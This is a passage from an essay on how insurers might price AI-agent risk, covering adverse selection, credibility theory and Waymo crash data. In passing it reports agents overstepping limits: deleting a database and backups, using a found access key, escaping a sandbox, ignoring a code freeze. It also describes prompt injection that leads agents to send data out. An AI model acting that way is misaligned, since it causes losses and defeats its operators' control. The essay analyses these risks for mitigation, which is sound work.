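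An accidental loss can still fall outside a policy. General liability insurance mainly covers injury and property damage, so a misdirected payment would more likely come under cyber, crime or professional cover. Morgan Lewis thinks a cyber policy may pay when an agent causes a conventional incident such as a data breach, but perhaps not when it makes a poor decision within its authority. The firm advises companies to keep logs of an agent's instructions, permissions and decisions, and of any human approvals. Those logs would also help prove that the company had forbidden what the agent did.

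Chance also has a statistical sense, in which losses aren't random if an attacker can make an agent fail whenever he likes. Leung and colleagues discuss agents that have access to private data, read content from strangers and can communicate with the outside world, a combination that the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Hidden instructions in the content can make such an agent send the data out. Filters catch about 95 percent of known attacks, which gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. Leung and colleagues conclude that the first response should be to remove one of the three features, and that insurance is no substitute for doing so.

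The invoice agent comes close to having all three. It reads documents from strangers, has access to the company's bank details and can send money out. If the payment system pays only accounts that the company has already approved, a forged invoice may still mislead the agent, but the money can't go to a new account belonging to the forger, and the remaining errors look much more like accidents.

### How much can an agent lose before anyone reacts?

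In April 2026, an AI agent deleted a company's database and backups in nine seconds. Salangsang (2026), in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, identifies the company as PocketOS. A person can't react fast enough to limit a loss like this, so it has to be limited some other way.

Suppose a faulty invoice agent could send one $50,000 payment per second. In ten minutes it would send $30 million. If the bank refuses to pay out more than $500,000 a day and someone checks the account every evening, the company can lose at most $500,000 before the check, however fast the agent pays and even if no one watches it during the day. But the bank has to enforce the cap, because the agent could ignore an instruction to stay below $500,000, just as Lemkin's agent ignored his code freeze.

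A daily cap doesn't stop small errors repeated over a long time. An agent that overpays 10,000 invoices by $40 each over a year loses $400,000 without coming near the cap. The evening check would have to compare payments with purchase orders to catch that.

Leung and colleagues count the maximum loss from several AI perils as bounded partly because a contract or claim limit caps it. That limit is enough for the insurer, but it is the wrong measure for deciding whether an agent may work alone, because the company or other people bear any loss above it.

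A general-purpose agent is harder to contain because its login gives it access to many systems, and it may be able to reach more than its owner intended. The PocketOS agent used an access key it found in a file, and OpenAI's agent escaped its sandbox. This problem probably grows as models improve. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic's Mythos-class models, with their safeguards disabled or circumvented, found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. A list of permissions therefore doesn't establish the maximum loss unless somebody has tested whether the agent can get around it.

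### What buyers know about their own safeguards

Adverse selection occurs when insurers charge everyone the same price, so worse risks buy cover and better risks leave. Trout and colleagues give the example of two voice agents that give customers financial advice. One has good output filters and suitable human oversight and the other doesn't, but they can look much the same to an insurer. Such differences in safeguards seem to matter. When researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from AI models of similar age and ability, the results varied dramatically, which Trout and colleagues attribute largely to the developers' safeguards.

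Suppose 100 companies each have an invoice agent that makes 10,000 payments a year. The 80 well-controlled agents each cause an average of one $50,000 loss a year, and the 20 badly controlled ones each cause six. The overall average is two losses, or $100,000, per company. An insurer that can't tell the two groups apart charges every company $130,000, including a 30 percent loading for its costs.

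This premium is a bargain for a company with a bad agent, which expects to lose $300,000. A company with a good agent expects to lose only $50,000, so it may decide to bear the risk itself. If half of the companies with good agents leave, the average expected loss among the remaining 60 companies rises to about $133,000 and the premium to about $173,000. More companies with good agents then leave. Once they have all left, the premium is $390,000 and every insured agent is badly controlled.

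At that point, outsiders who treat insurance as a certificate would have it backwards, since the uninsured agents would be the safe ones.

There is weak evidence that this has begun. In a survey by the Geneva Association (2026), firms that used generative AI extensively or had already had serious AI incidents tended to be more interested in insurance. The evidence is weak because heavy users have more to lose but aren't necessarily careless, and an insurer can charge them by usage. A company that has had an incident may also have fixed the cause and become a better risk than similar companies.

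Adverse selection also requires buyers to know their own risk, and many probably don't. A company that has never tested its agent can't judge whether $130,000 is too much. An insurer that has examined fifty similar agents might know more about that agent's risk than the company does. Customers can also keep lower-risk companies in the pool by requiring insurance in their contracts.

An insurer can discourage bad risks with a large deductible, since a company that expects six losses will expect to pay it six times. It can also require audits, certificates or incident reports, as the Geneva Association suggests. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) proposes mutual pools for each industry, modelled on the clubs through which shipowners have insured each other since 1855. Members would pay for each other's losses, so they would have a reason to demand good safeguards, but they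 would still need a way to check those safeguards.

Moral hazard arises after a company buys insurance. The invoice clerk costs $40,000 a year and prevents 60 percent of the losses, or $60,000 a year, so an uninsured company keeps the clerk. Suppose the company then buys full cover at a premium that doesn't depend on whether it has a clerk, as may well happen with silent cover. Dismissing the clerk would save the company $40,000 a year and cost the insurer $60,000 in extra claims.

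A deductible can restore the incentive. The clerk prevents 1.2 losses a year, so if every loss is $50,000, the company will keep the clerk once the deductible exceeds about $33,300 per loss. If the policy expressly allows unsupervised operation, the insurer has already charged for the clerk's absence. The moral hazard is then that the company may neglect controls the insurer can't easily see, such as keeping the list of approved accounts up to date.

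### Is the premium worth paying?

At the average loss rate, the invoice company would do better to keep its clerk. It could buy cover for unsupervised operation, but the premium would be $130,000 a year. With the clerk, the expected loss falls to $40,000 and the premium to $52,000. The clerk's time costs another $40,000, so the company pays $92,000 in total, $38,000 less than it would pay unsupervised.

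Running an agent without supervision becomes slightly cheaper if the insurer can recognise that it is well controlled. At one loss per 10,000 payments instead of two, the unsupervised premium is $65,000, while the premium with a clerk plus the clerk's time comes to $66,000. When the insurer can't tell which agents are well controlled, even companies that have such agents will find it cheaper to keep the clerk.

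Browne Jacobson reports that insurers are beginning to distinguish supervised AI from systems that run with little or no human intervention. The firm expects companies that can't document their oversight to face restricted cover, exclusions or much higher premiums.

Rare large losses make cover even more expensive. Suppose a general-purpose agent has the same expected annual loss as the invoice agent, $100,000, but it comes from a 1 percent chance each year of losing $10 million. If the insurer adds a capital charge of 5 percent of the average loss in the worst 5 percent of years, the general-purpose agent's premium is about $230,000, compared with about $144,000 for the invoice agent if that agent's losses are independent. Trout and colleagues warn that diversification can fail entirely when a single loss is far larger than all the premiums an insurer collects, because each new policy then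 adds exposure to catastrophe faster than it adds premium.

In a Geneva Association survey that Trout and colleagues cite, more than two-thirds of business leaders said they would pay at least 10 percent more in premiums for dedicated generative AI cover. This shows demand, but a company that pays $50,000 a year for its existing insurance may have meant only an extra $5,000. The Geneva Association expects high premiums and low limits to make cover inaccessible to many smaller businesses.

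### What insurers say they cover

Leung and colleagues studied how insurers treat AI risks in practice. They compared 55 threats, from hallucination (false output that looks plausible) to deepfake fraud, with 26 insurance items: 14 products or endorsements that expressly cover AI, six older types of policy and six kinds of exclusion. Three people independently coded each of the 1,430 combinations as covered, silent, excluded or without a public position, using language models to help find sources. They discussed disagreements and used the more cautious code when they couldn't agree.

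They found a public position for 461 combinations, of which 53 percent were affirmative cover, 28 percent silent and 20 percent excluded. More than half of the items were AI products, and a small specialist product counts as much as a type of policy that thousands of companies hold, so the 53 percent doesn't measure how much AI risk insurers cover. It is compatible with the estimate that over 90 percent of insurers' exposure to agents comes from silent cover.

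The study sorts the threats into four tiers:

- Several insurers expressly cover some threats, such as hallucination and model drift, a gradual decline in a model's accuracy.
- Others mostly depend on policies that don't mention them. An example is shadow AI, the use of AI tools by employees without the company's approval.
- Some insurers exclude certain threats. Leung and colleagues regard this as a commercial choice, because other insurers cover many of the same ones.
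- Three cases lie outside conventional private insurance: the lethal trifecta, companies that knowingly exaggerate their use of AI, and the dependence of many policyholders on a few model providers. Only the last is a new problem for insurance, in their view.

"Rogue agents" don't fit into a single tier. Five items cover them, two older types of policy don't mention them, and three exclusions rule them out. Five insurers publicly offer this cover, which suggests that the market doesn't generally treat an agent's disobedience as the policyholder's intentional act.

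Leung and colleagues are stricter about shadow AI, meaning AI tools that employees use without approval. It fails their test on intentional acts because employees choose to use the tools. This seems too harsh. An employee who pastes a client list into an unapproved chatbot wants to save time, not to leak the list, so under the rule most courts apply, the leak would probably be an accident.

The study's main limitation is that it codes what insurers say publicly, not what they pay. If a product page names hallucination, the coders count it as covered, even though the contract might remove much of that cover. Leung and colleagues therefore treat their count of affirmative cover as an upper bound. They have no claims data because none of the AI products has a sufficiently detailed published loss history.

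A companion study compared the threats with 3,054 publicly documented AI incidents from 2024 to 2026 and found little relation between how widely insurers cover a threat and how often it occurs. Seven products cover model drift, which had no recorded incidents, while only three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Drift may cause losses that nobody reports. Even so, companies have little reason to assume that insurers have concentrated on the most frequent threats.

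### Fewer incidents per use, but larger losses

Trout and colleagues tried to measure whether AI is becoming safer per unit of use, as road safety researchers do with deaths per mile. Their incident index averages four series, each set to 1 in 2023 where data exist: reports in a public incident database, lawsuits, and two series of disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic about matters such as banned accounts and harmful content. Their usage index combines the number of users and messages, the volume of text models process, and business spending on AI models, which gets double weight.

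By 2025 the incident index had risen to 3.8 and the usage index to 19.3, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80 percent. Leaving out any one series gives a fall of between 69 and 89 percent. Of the 45 versions of the calculation that leave out one or two series, 44 show a clear decline. The exception relies only on the companies' disclosures, which lack much of the data for 2023.

Trout and colleagues have serious doubts about their own index. Three yearly figures are too few to establish a trend statistically. The incidents mix actual harm with thwarted misuse and unproven legal claims, and the usage figures come mostly from consumers, although the paper is about businesses that deploy agents. Companies also have good reason not to disclose their failures. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting has grown as AI incidents have become less newsworthy, which would make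 the decline look larger than it was. Some of the decline may also come from users learning where AI works reliably.

Their only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while daily messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by about 12 percent. The real improvement could be larger if OpenAI also got better at detecting violations. But account bans are weak evidence of whether an agent can be trusted with payments.

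The worst losses appear to be growing. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy, which the airline later had to honour. In 2025 the solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google, saying it had lost contracts worth tens of millions of dollars because of false statements in Google's AI search results. Trout and colleagues expect some wrongful death suits over chatbots to settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars each.

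Some of this growth would have happened anyway, because the largest of many incidents tends to be larger than the largest of a few. That effect is unlikely to explain a jump from a refund to tens of millions, though a sum claimed in a lawsuit is not yet a loss. These cases all concern what an AI system told people, not agents moving money or deleting data by themselves.

If incidents per use fall by 80 percent while the average loss per incident rises fivefold, an insurer's expected loss per use stays the same. The premium would probably still rise, because the insurer needs more capital to cover a few large losses than many small ones.

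## How much can a short loss record prove?

Suppose the invoice agent works for a year without a clerk, makes 10,000 payments and causes no losses. The class rate is 2 losses per 10,000 payments, so the company asks its insurer for a lower premium. But an agent that causes losses at exactly the class rate has a 14 percent chance of having the same record by luck (0.9998 to the power of 10,000).

### The rule of three

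A clean record doesn't show that the loss rate is zero, but it does make high rates unlikely. If each payment independently causes a loss with probability p, the chance of n payments in a row without a loss is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is only 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

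p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 clean payments, the 95 percent upper bound is therefore 3 losses per 10,000, which is higher than the class rate. The company needs 15,000 clean payments to bring the bound down to the class rate, and 30,000 to bring it down to 1 per 10,000. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons for use when a published complication rate is zero, or when they haven't yet had a disaster with a procedure themselves.

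The bound is a useful warning but a poor basis for a price. An insurer that used it would charge for 3 losses per 10,000, or $195,000 a year with a 30 percent loading. A company with no record pays $130,000, so a year without losses would raise the premium. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire like this when used in later decisions.

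A vague prior belief doesn't solve the problem, because there are several to choose from and they give different estimates. If the insurer initially treats every loss rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, its estimate after the clean year is about 1 loss per 10,000. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives about half that estimate, and so about half the premium. The paper recommends being "candid" rather than conservative and using the information one has. For an insurer, that information is mostly the class rate.

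A clean record is much weaker evidence about rare, large losses. A general-purpose agent with a 1 percent chance each year of losing $10 million has a 97 percent chance of three clean years, but an agent ten times as likely to lose that much still has a 73 percent chance. By the rule of three, it would take 300 clean years to bring the upper bound on the annual chance of a loss down to 1 percent. An insurer could instead watch 300 such agents for one year, but this works only if the agents fail independently, and agents that run on the same AI model may not.

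### Where the standard of 1,082 claims comes from

Insurers have long had to decide how much weight to give a customer's own record. The oldest method is limited-fluctuation credibility. The textbook chapter *Limited fluctuation credibility theory* traces it to a 1914 paper by Albert Mowbray on workers' compensation. "Credibility" here means statistical weight, so an actuary can give a record low credibility without doubting its accuracy.

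The method starts by asking how many claims an insurer needs before it can rely on a record alone. A common answer is enough to have a 90 percent chance that the observed number of claims is within 5 percent of the true average. If claims arrive at random at a steady rate (a Poisson process), a risk that produces m claims on average has a standard deviation of √m. In a normal distribution, 90 percent of outcomes fall within 1.645 standard deviations of the average, so the insurer needs

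1.645 × √m = 0.05 × m

which gives m = (1.645/0.05)², or 1,082 claims.

At the class rate, the invoice agent would need 5.4 million payments, or 541 years, to produce 1,082 claims. With fewer claims, the insurer gives the record a credibility weight of Z = √(n/1,082), where n is the number of claims, and the class rate gets the rest. Two claims give the record a weight of 0.04. A clean record has no claims, so it gets no weight, however long it is. An actuary can avoid this absurd result by counting payments instead of claims, but 10,000 of the required 5.4 million payments also give a weight of only 0.04.

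The threshold is a convention because both the 90 percent and the 5 percent are arbitrary, as Atkinson (2019) explains in *Credibility Methods Applied to Life, Health, and Pensions*. An insurer that wanted a 98 percent chance of being within 1 percent would need about 54,000 claims. American pension rules nonetheless set full credibility at 1,082 deaths, and a plan with fewer than 100 deaths must use the tax authority's standard mortality table unchanged.

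The 1,082-claim threshold also assumes that every claim is the same size. If sizes vary, the insurer must multiply it by 1 + CV², where CV (the coefficient of variation) is the standard deviation of claim sizes divided by their average. If invoice losses have a standard deviation three times their average, the threshold rises to 10,820. In Atkinson's example of 273 deaths among life insurance customers, the record gets a weight of 0.51 if the actuary counts deaths and 0.38 if she counts dollars.

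### How Bühlmann weighs a record against its class

The 1,082 standard doesn't account for how well the class rate predicts each agent's losses. If all invoice agents are nearly identical, it predicts them very well, and an insurer should mostly ignore one agent's good or bad luck. If the agents differ widely, the insurer should give more weight to the agent's own record. In 1967 the Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann made that weight depend on how much the members of a class differ.

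Let v be the variance within risks, meaning how much a single payment's result varies by chance for a given agent, averaged over the class. Let a be the variance between risks, meaning how much the agents' true loss rates differ. The insurer estimates an agent's loss rate as

Z × (own record) + (1 − Z) × (class rate)

The own record is wrong by chance, with an average squared error of v/n after n payments. The class rate is wrong because this agent isn't the average agent, with an average squared error of a. These errors are uncorrelated, so the average squared error of the blend is

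Z² × v/n + (1 − Z)² × a

It is smallest where Z × v/n = (1 − Z) × a. Solving for Z gives

Z = n/(n + K), with K = v/a

In Bühlmann's original version, n is the number of periods of equal exposure, such as years. In the Bühlmann-Straub version of 1970, n is the number of units of exposure, so a year with 20,000 payments counts twice as much as a year with 10,000. K is the amount of experience at which the agent's own record and the class rate get equal weight.

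Suppose K is 50,000 payments for invoice agents. Because losses are rare, v is almost equal to the class rate of 0.0002. The agents' true rates then have a standard deviation of about 0.6 losses per 10,000 payments. If those rates follow a gamma distribution, a common assumption, roughly nine in ten agents have a true rate between 1.1 and 3.1 losses per 10,000. *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, a chapter in an open actuarial textbook, shows that with this distribution Bühlmann's formula gives exactly the same answer as a full Bayesian calculation.

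| Agent's own record | Z | Estimated losses per 10,000 | Premium for 10,000 payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.00 | $130,000 |
| 10,000 payments, no losses | 0.17 | 1.67 | $108,000 |
| 10,000 payments, six losses | 0.17 | 2.67 | $173,000 |
| 50,000 payments, no losses | 0.50 | 1.00 | $65,000 |

The clean year brings a discount of about $22,000. The formula raises the premium just as slowly after a bad year. An agent with six losses in a year costs its insurer $300,000, but its next premium is only $173,000.

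The discount doesn't justify dismissing the clerk, who costs $40,000 a year and prevents 60 percent of losses. Dismissal saves money once the insurer's estimate falls below about 1.03 losses per 10,000 payments, which takes 47,500 payments without a loss, or almost five years. Even an agent with a true rate of 1 per 10,000 has less than a 1 percent chance of making that many payments without a loss.

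A clean record is weaker evidence if the company still has its clerk, because the clerk stopped 60 percent of the losses that the agent would otherwise have caused. Ten thousand clean payments with the clerk therefore provide only as much evidence as about 4,000 without one. Z is then 0.07, the estimate falls only to 1.85, and the company would need almost twelve clean years before dismissing the clerk saved money. It could learn faster by also counting the payments the clerk rejected, since each would have been a loss.

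### What is left of the record after a model update?

All of these formulas assume that the agent stays the same. The textbook chapter explicitly assumes that the policyholder's exposure to loss doesn't change over time. But an AI agent can change overnight when its developer replaces the underlying model.

Suppose the insurer decides that, after an update, each earlier payment counts as a fifth of a payment by the new version. The clean year then counts as 2,000 payments, Z falls from 0.17 to 0.04, and the estimate rises from 1.67 to 1.92 losses per 10,000. The premium rises to $125,000, which removes most of the discount.

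Regular updates can stop the company from ever building a long enough record. If an update arrives every year and cuts the weight of earlier experience to a fifth, the record just before each update counts as 10,000 + 2,000 + 400 and so on, or at most 12,500 payments. Z can never exceed 0.2, even after decades without a loss. To reach the 47,500 payments at which the clerk is no longer worth the cost, each update would have to preserve at least 79 percent of the record's weight.

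It may be optimistic to assume yearly updates. Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks agents can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months. They conclude that "actuarial data moats will erode quickly", meaning that an insurer with years of claims data won't keep its advantage over new competitors for long.

The one-fifth is only a judgement, and classical credibility theory offers no way to calculate it. Engineers who assess safety-critical software have worked on this problem for longer, and some reject old evidence entirely. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) holds that tests support a reliability claim only for the version tested, and that frequent updates to driverless cars may make the required testing infeasible. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) cites a recommendation for the two most demanding safety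 levels: a million hours of operation, at least two years of experience and detailed documentation of even minor changes. A company that rents its AI model from a developer may be unable to provide that documentation.

Other approaches keep part of the old evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a driverless car that moves to a new area, where the assessor is 90 percent confident that conditions are no worse. After 200 failure-free test scenarios in the new area, the assessor's confidence in the car is 84.4 percent. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old area raises it to 89.9 percent, but more old evidence beyond that adds almost nothing. This limit depends on the assessor's beliefs, including how sure she was that the new area is no worse. More failure-free scenarios from the new area raise confidence much more. If the same reasoning applies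 to an updated AI agent, as is plausible, the company can't make up for doubts about the update with a longer record of the old version.

A long record can make the insurer's estimate less accurate if the update made the agent worse. Suppose an agent has made 100,000 payments without a loss, so the insurer estimates 0.67 losses per 10,000 payments. An update raises the true rate to 6, and the agent causes six losses in its next 10,000 payments. The insurer's new estimate is only 1.0 if it counts the old record in full, compared with 2.67 if it discards that record. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) describes this effect in engineering, where having more data on the old system makes the estimate approach the new system's true failure rate more slowly.

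Companies also update agents because something went wrong. Restarting the count from zero after each fix makes the agent's record look better than it is. Suppose the fixes do nothing and the true loss rate stays at 2 per 10,000 payments. A company that restarts its count after every loss will still reach 10,000 clean payments in a row, after about 32,000 payments and six losses on average. According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), Littlewood and Wright showed in 1997 that it is more conservative to count both the failure and the earlier successes, and to assume that the fix changed nothing.

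The same paper shows how much the starting beliefs matter. Under one standard form of prior, three different sets of beliefs each required 4,602 failure-free uses of a piece of software. A conservative method, which assumes the least favourable prior consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs, required about 47,000 to 52,000.

### What 648 Waymo crashes can teach an insurer

Driverless cars are the closest thing to an AI agent with a substantial public record. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) applies credibility theory to Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The data cover 648 crashes between June 2025 and April 2026, which Waymo reported to the federal road safety regulator. Jang estimates from Waymo's published totals that the cars drove about 116 million miles in that time, with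 a plausible range of 100 to 130 million.

| City | Crashes | Million miles | Own rate per million miles | Z | Blended rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

These weights imply a K of about 56 million miles. Austin's own crash rate is 40 percent higher than Los Angeles's, but its blended rate is almost the same because Waymo has driven so few miles in Austin.

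The weights are low for so many crashes. If each city had a steady crash rate, chance could hardly explain the gap between Phoenix and Los Angeles, and the Bühlmann-Straub formula would give a K of less than 1 million miles and weights above 0.9 in every city. Jang instead measured how much each city's rate varied between software versions and calendar quarters, and the weights imply roughly 25 times as much variation as a steady rate would produce. When a risk keeps changing, even a hundred crashes may not be enough to establish its rate.

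Some of that variation may be an artefact of the data. Jang's main model includes a separate effect on the crash rate for each city, each software version, and each combination of the two. The regulator's file identifies only three versions, and one of them accounts for about 99 percent of the crashes. The public mileage isn't broken down by version, so it is hard to tell whether a version had few crashes because it was safe or because it was rarely driven. The model estimates that the dominant version's crash rate is roughly 14 times its predecessor's, which is hard to believe as a measure of safety. Jang acknowledges that an insurer with mileage and claims for each update would learn much more.

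Jang also wanted to predict crash rates in cities where Waymo has no record. A small neural network learned which cities resemble each other, as Boston and San Francisco do, by comparing 5,239 map cells in seven cities on features such as roads, population and past crashes by human drivers. The prediction for a new city could then rely mainly on data from its closest match.

So far this learned similarity hasn't improved predictions. Jang left out each of the four cities in turn and predicted its crashes from the other three. Using one average rate for all cities gave a total log-likelihood of −133 (closer to zero is better). Treating the cities as related but equally similar gave −28, and the learned similarity gave −30. This may be partly because the network ranks Phoenix and Austin as the most similar pair, even though they have the lowest and highest crash rates.

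Jang blames the small number of cities. In simulations, Waymo would need to operate in about twelve cities before one such test had an 80 percent chance of favouring the learned similarity over a simpler measure of distance between cities. But the simulations assumed that crash rates follow the learned similarity, so they aren't evidence that they do. They estimate only how many cities it would take to confirm the idea if it is right.

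The forecasts for new cities also look far too low. The median forecast is 0.98 crashes per million miles for Denver, 1.18 for Boston and 0.68 for Miami, while every existing city has at least 2.9. The formula in Jang's appendix leaves out the effect of the software version. Adding back the estimated effect of the dominant version multiplies the forecasts by about six, which brings them into line with the existing cities. The corrected forecasts are still very uncertain, and the upper end of the 95 percent interval for Miami is about 250 times the lower end.

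Not every reported crash leads to an insurance claim, and the regulator's file includes crashes that weren't Waymo's fault. In an earlier period of 25.3 million miles, Waymo had only eleven liability claims, or 0.43 per million miles, compared with more than five crashes per million miles in the regulator's file. The low claim rate is good for Waymo, and insurers can compare it with the rate for human drivers, but it gives them far fewer events to learn from.

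### What agents lack that driverless cars have

Waymo's insurer has a clear unit of exposure, but an agent's could be a payment, a task, an hour of work or a dollar moved, and the choice can change the result. Suppose the invoice agent starts paying each invoice in ten instalments, so that it makes 100,000 payments a year for the same work. If the insurer keeps K at 50,000 payments, a clean year gets a weight of 0.67 instead of 0.17, although it provides no more evidence about the agent. A defined role helps because the insurer can write the unit into the policy, but a general-purpose agent may book a flight in one task and rewrite a database in the next, so one unit may not suit all its work.

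Agents also don't belong to a class with a known loss rate. The rate of 2 losses per 10,000 in the invoice example is invented, and no insurer could look up the real one. Xu and colleagues point out that systematic claim histories for agents don't exist yet. They used records of cyber incidents and software failures to check how large losses might be, but not how often agents cause them. They compare this lack of claims data with the early years of cyber, terrorism and pandemic insurance, when insurers also had to work from scenarios. With a Z of 0.17, five sixths of the estimate comes from the class rate, so if an insurer has to guess that rate, most of the price is based on a guess.

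An AI agent's software is less stable than Waymo's and harder to track. Waymo's crash reports include the software version. A company's agent depends on a model, written instructions, connected tools and permissions, and a change to any of them may alter its loss rate.

Finally, Waymo has to report its crashes, while a company that loses money to a forged invoice may tell nobody. It may not know about the loss yet, because the real supplier might take months to ask about the missing payment. The most recent part of a clean record is therefore the least reliable. Trout and colleagues want governments to require disclosure of severe AI incidents, as American securities rules do for cyber incidents. They also propose a shared industry database, and a voluntary, anonymous one modelled on NASA's system for reporting aviation safety problems. These measures would help insurers set class rates,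 but they cover only incidents, and insurers would still need to know how many payments went well.

### The choice of class can decide the answer

Any agent belongs to many classes. An insurer could group the invoice agent with all invoice agents, with agents that can pay only approved accounts, or with everything that runs on the same AI model. Suppose these classes have 2, 0.5 and 10 losses per 10,000 payments, and the same K of 50,000. After the same clean year, the estimated loss rates are 1.67, 0.42 and 8.3 per 10,000 payments, and the premiums are about $108,000, $27,000 and $542,000. The company will argue for the approved-accounts class because it has the lowest premium. It may be right, but an insurer that lets customers choose their class will soon undercharge many of them.

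Atkinson sees a "potentially large flaw" in limited-fluctuation credibility because the comparison rate may not be relevant. An industry average can make the estimate worse if it includes insurers with different customers and underwriting standards.

The spread of loss rates within a class matters as well as the average. In the earlier pool of 80 well-controlled agents (1 loss per 10,000 payments) and 20 badly controlled ones (6 per 10,000), the average is still 2, but the agents differ much more. K is only 5,000, so a clean year gets a weight of 0.67, and Bühlmann's formula estimates 0.67 losses per 10,000. This is impossibly low, since even the well-controlled agents have a rate of 1. The formula is a straight-line approximation, and it fits badly when a class consists of two distinct groups.

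An exact calculation gives a badly controlled agent only a 0.25 percent chance of a clean year, against 37 percent for a well-controlled one. After a clean year, the agent therefore has a 99.8 percent chance of being well controlled, and its expected loss rate is 1.01, just below the 1.03 threshold under which dismissing the clerk saves money. So the same clean year can justify dismissing the clerk or fall far short of justifying it, depending on what the insurer believes about agents it has never seen fail. A short record can be good for ruling out terrible agents, but it can't distinguish a good agent from an excellent one.

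Actuaries have long wanted to depend less on hand-picked classes. In *Experience Rating and Credibility*, Bühlmann sought a method that no longer needed homogeneous groups. *Credibility Clustering for Experience Rating* (2026) proposes an automated way to sort group life insurance policies into risk groups. *In-Context Learning Enhanced Credibility Transformer* (Padayachy, Richman and colleagues, 2025) goes further and uses a neural network that retrieves similar policies for each prediction. In tests on French motor insurance, it could also price car brands that weren't in its training data.

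A newly released AI model resembles a new car brand, but the French network had a large body of claims to draw on, and the features insurers record about a car have predicted claims for decades. Nobody yet knows which features of an AI agent predict claims. As Phoenix and Austin show, two risks can look alike on every recorded feature and still have very different loss rates.

### Letting old experience fade

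An insurer can gradually reduce the weight it gives an old loss record, rather than either keeping or discarding it. *Logistic Credibility with Temporal Decay* (Morris, 2026) multiplies the weight of a year's experience by a factor λ for each further year that passes, and estimates λ and the credibility weight together from the data.

Morris tested it on the commercial motor business of 96 American insurers from 1998 to 2007, holding back the last two years to check the predictions. Prediction error was 25 percent lower than with standard Bühlmann-Straub, with a 90 percent interval of 7 to 42 percent. The best λ was about 0.84 for mid-sized insurers, 0.60 for small ones and 0.13 for large ones, so for a large insurer the year before last counted only about an eighth as much as last year.

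Much of the improvement came from other changes. A single K for everyone gave a typical small insurer a weight of 0.16, while a K estimated from small insurers alone gave 0.85. An actuary who adjusted K, the comparison rate and the decay by hand came within about 2.5 percent of the new method's accuracy overall, but did worse for small insurers.

This is encouraging for agents because it shows that data can determine how quickly past experience becomes less relevant. However, each "account" in the test was an entire insurance company with ten years of results, and an account without history still gets a weight near zero. Morris prefers at least five years per account, and few agents will run that long on anything like the same model.

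It would probably also make more sense to apply the decay at each update than each year, and to apply more of it after a new model than after a small change to the instructions. A driver or a haulage firm changes gradually, whereas an agent may stay the same for eight months and then change in a day. A yearly λ would discard good evidence during those eight months and keep too much outdated evidence afterwards. Estimating how much decay each kind of update needs would require claims from many agents before and after many updates, so for now an insurer would have to set the amounts by judgement or from tests of the new version.

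An insurer can also limit the possible loss while the new record is still short. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a driverless car starts in a small deployment that expands as evidence of safe operation accumulates. For the invoice agent, the bank could cut the daily cap from $500,000 to $50,000 after each update and raise it again in steps. This would limit the damage from a bad update, but if each new update arrives before the steps are complete, the agent will never get back to its full cap.

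## Can tests and action logs show when human review can stop?

An insurer that must wait years for a loss record, and partly start again after each update to the agent, has good reason to test the agent instead. Trout and colleagues expect actuarial tables to keep lagging behind AI agents, because new uses and weaknesses appear every few months. They want insurers to treat test scores as "quasi-actuarial" data, using them in place of a claims history to calculate the expected loss. The insurer would then adjust the price for the agent's design, safeguards and the industry it works in.

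They have in mind performance tests that give the agent realistic work, red teams that attack it, and chaos tests that break parts of the surrounding system to see how the agent responds. They compare this to penetration testing in cyber insurance, where hired hackers try to break into a customer's network. Insurers would repeat the tests regularly instead of relying on customers' unverified answers to an annual questionnaire.

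### What a test can add to a short record

Suppose all of the invoice agent's losses come from paying forged invoices, and one invoice in 200 is forged. An average agent pays 4 percent of the forgeries, which gives the class rate of 2 losses per 10,000 payments. An insurer sends one company's agent 500 forged invoices in a test environment, and the agent pays five of them, or 1 percent. Since 10,000 real invoices would include 50 forgeries, the agent's estimated loss rate is 0.5 per 10,000 payments, with a 95 percent range from about 0.2 to 1.2. In live use, the agent would take ten years to receive 500 forgeries.

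The estimate depends on how many forgeries arrive, which the test can't measure. If one invoice in 50 is a forgery, the same agent causes 2 losses per 10,000 payments. Usage data can help estimate how often forgeries arrive, and Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers get this data from AI model and cloud providers.

The estimate also assumes that criminals send the same kinds of forgery as the testers. If they find a kind that succeeds 20 percent of the time and send nothing else, the loss rate rises to 10 per 10,000. A red team may find that weakness first, but a few days of failed attacks are only weak evidence that criminals would fail if they kept trying for months.

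An insurer would therefore give the test less weight than live experience. The 500 forgeries correspond to 100,000 live payments. If the insurer counts all 100,000 and uses a K of 50,000, the credibility formula lowers the estimated loss rate from 2 to 1.0 per 10,000. If it counts only a fifth of them, the estimate is 1.57. To find the right discount, insurers would have to compare the test scores of many agents with their later claims, and hardly any such claims exist yet.

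### From an action log to a price

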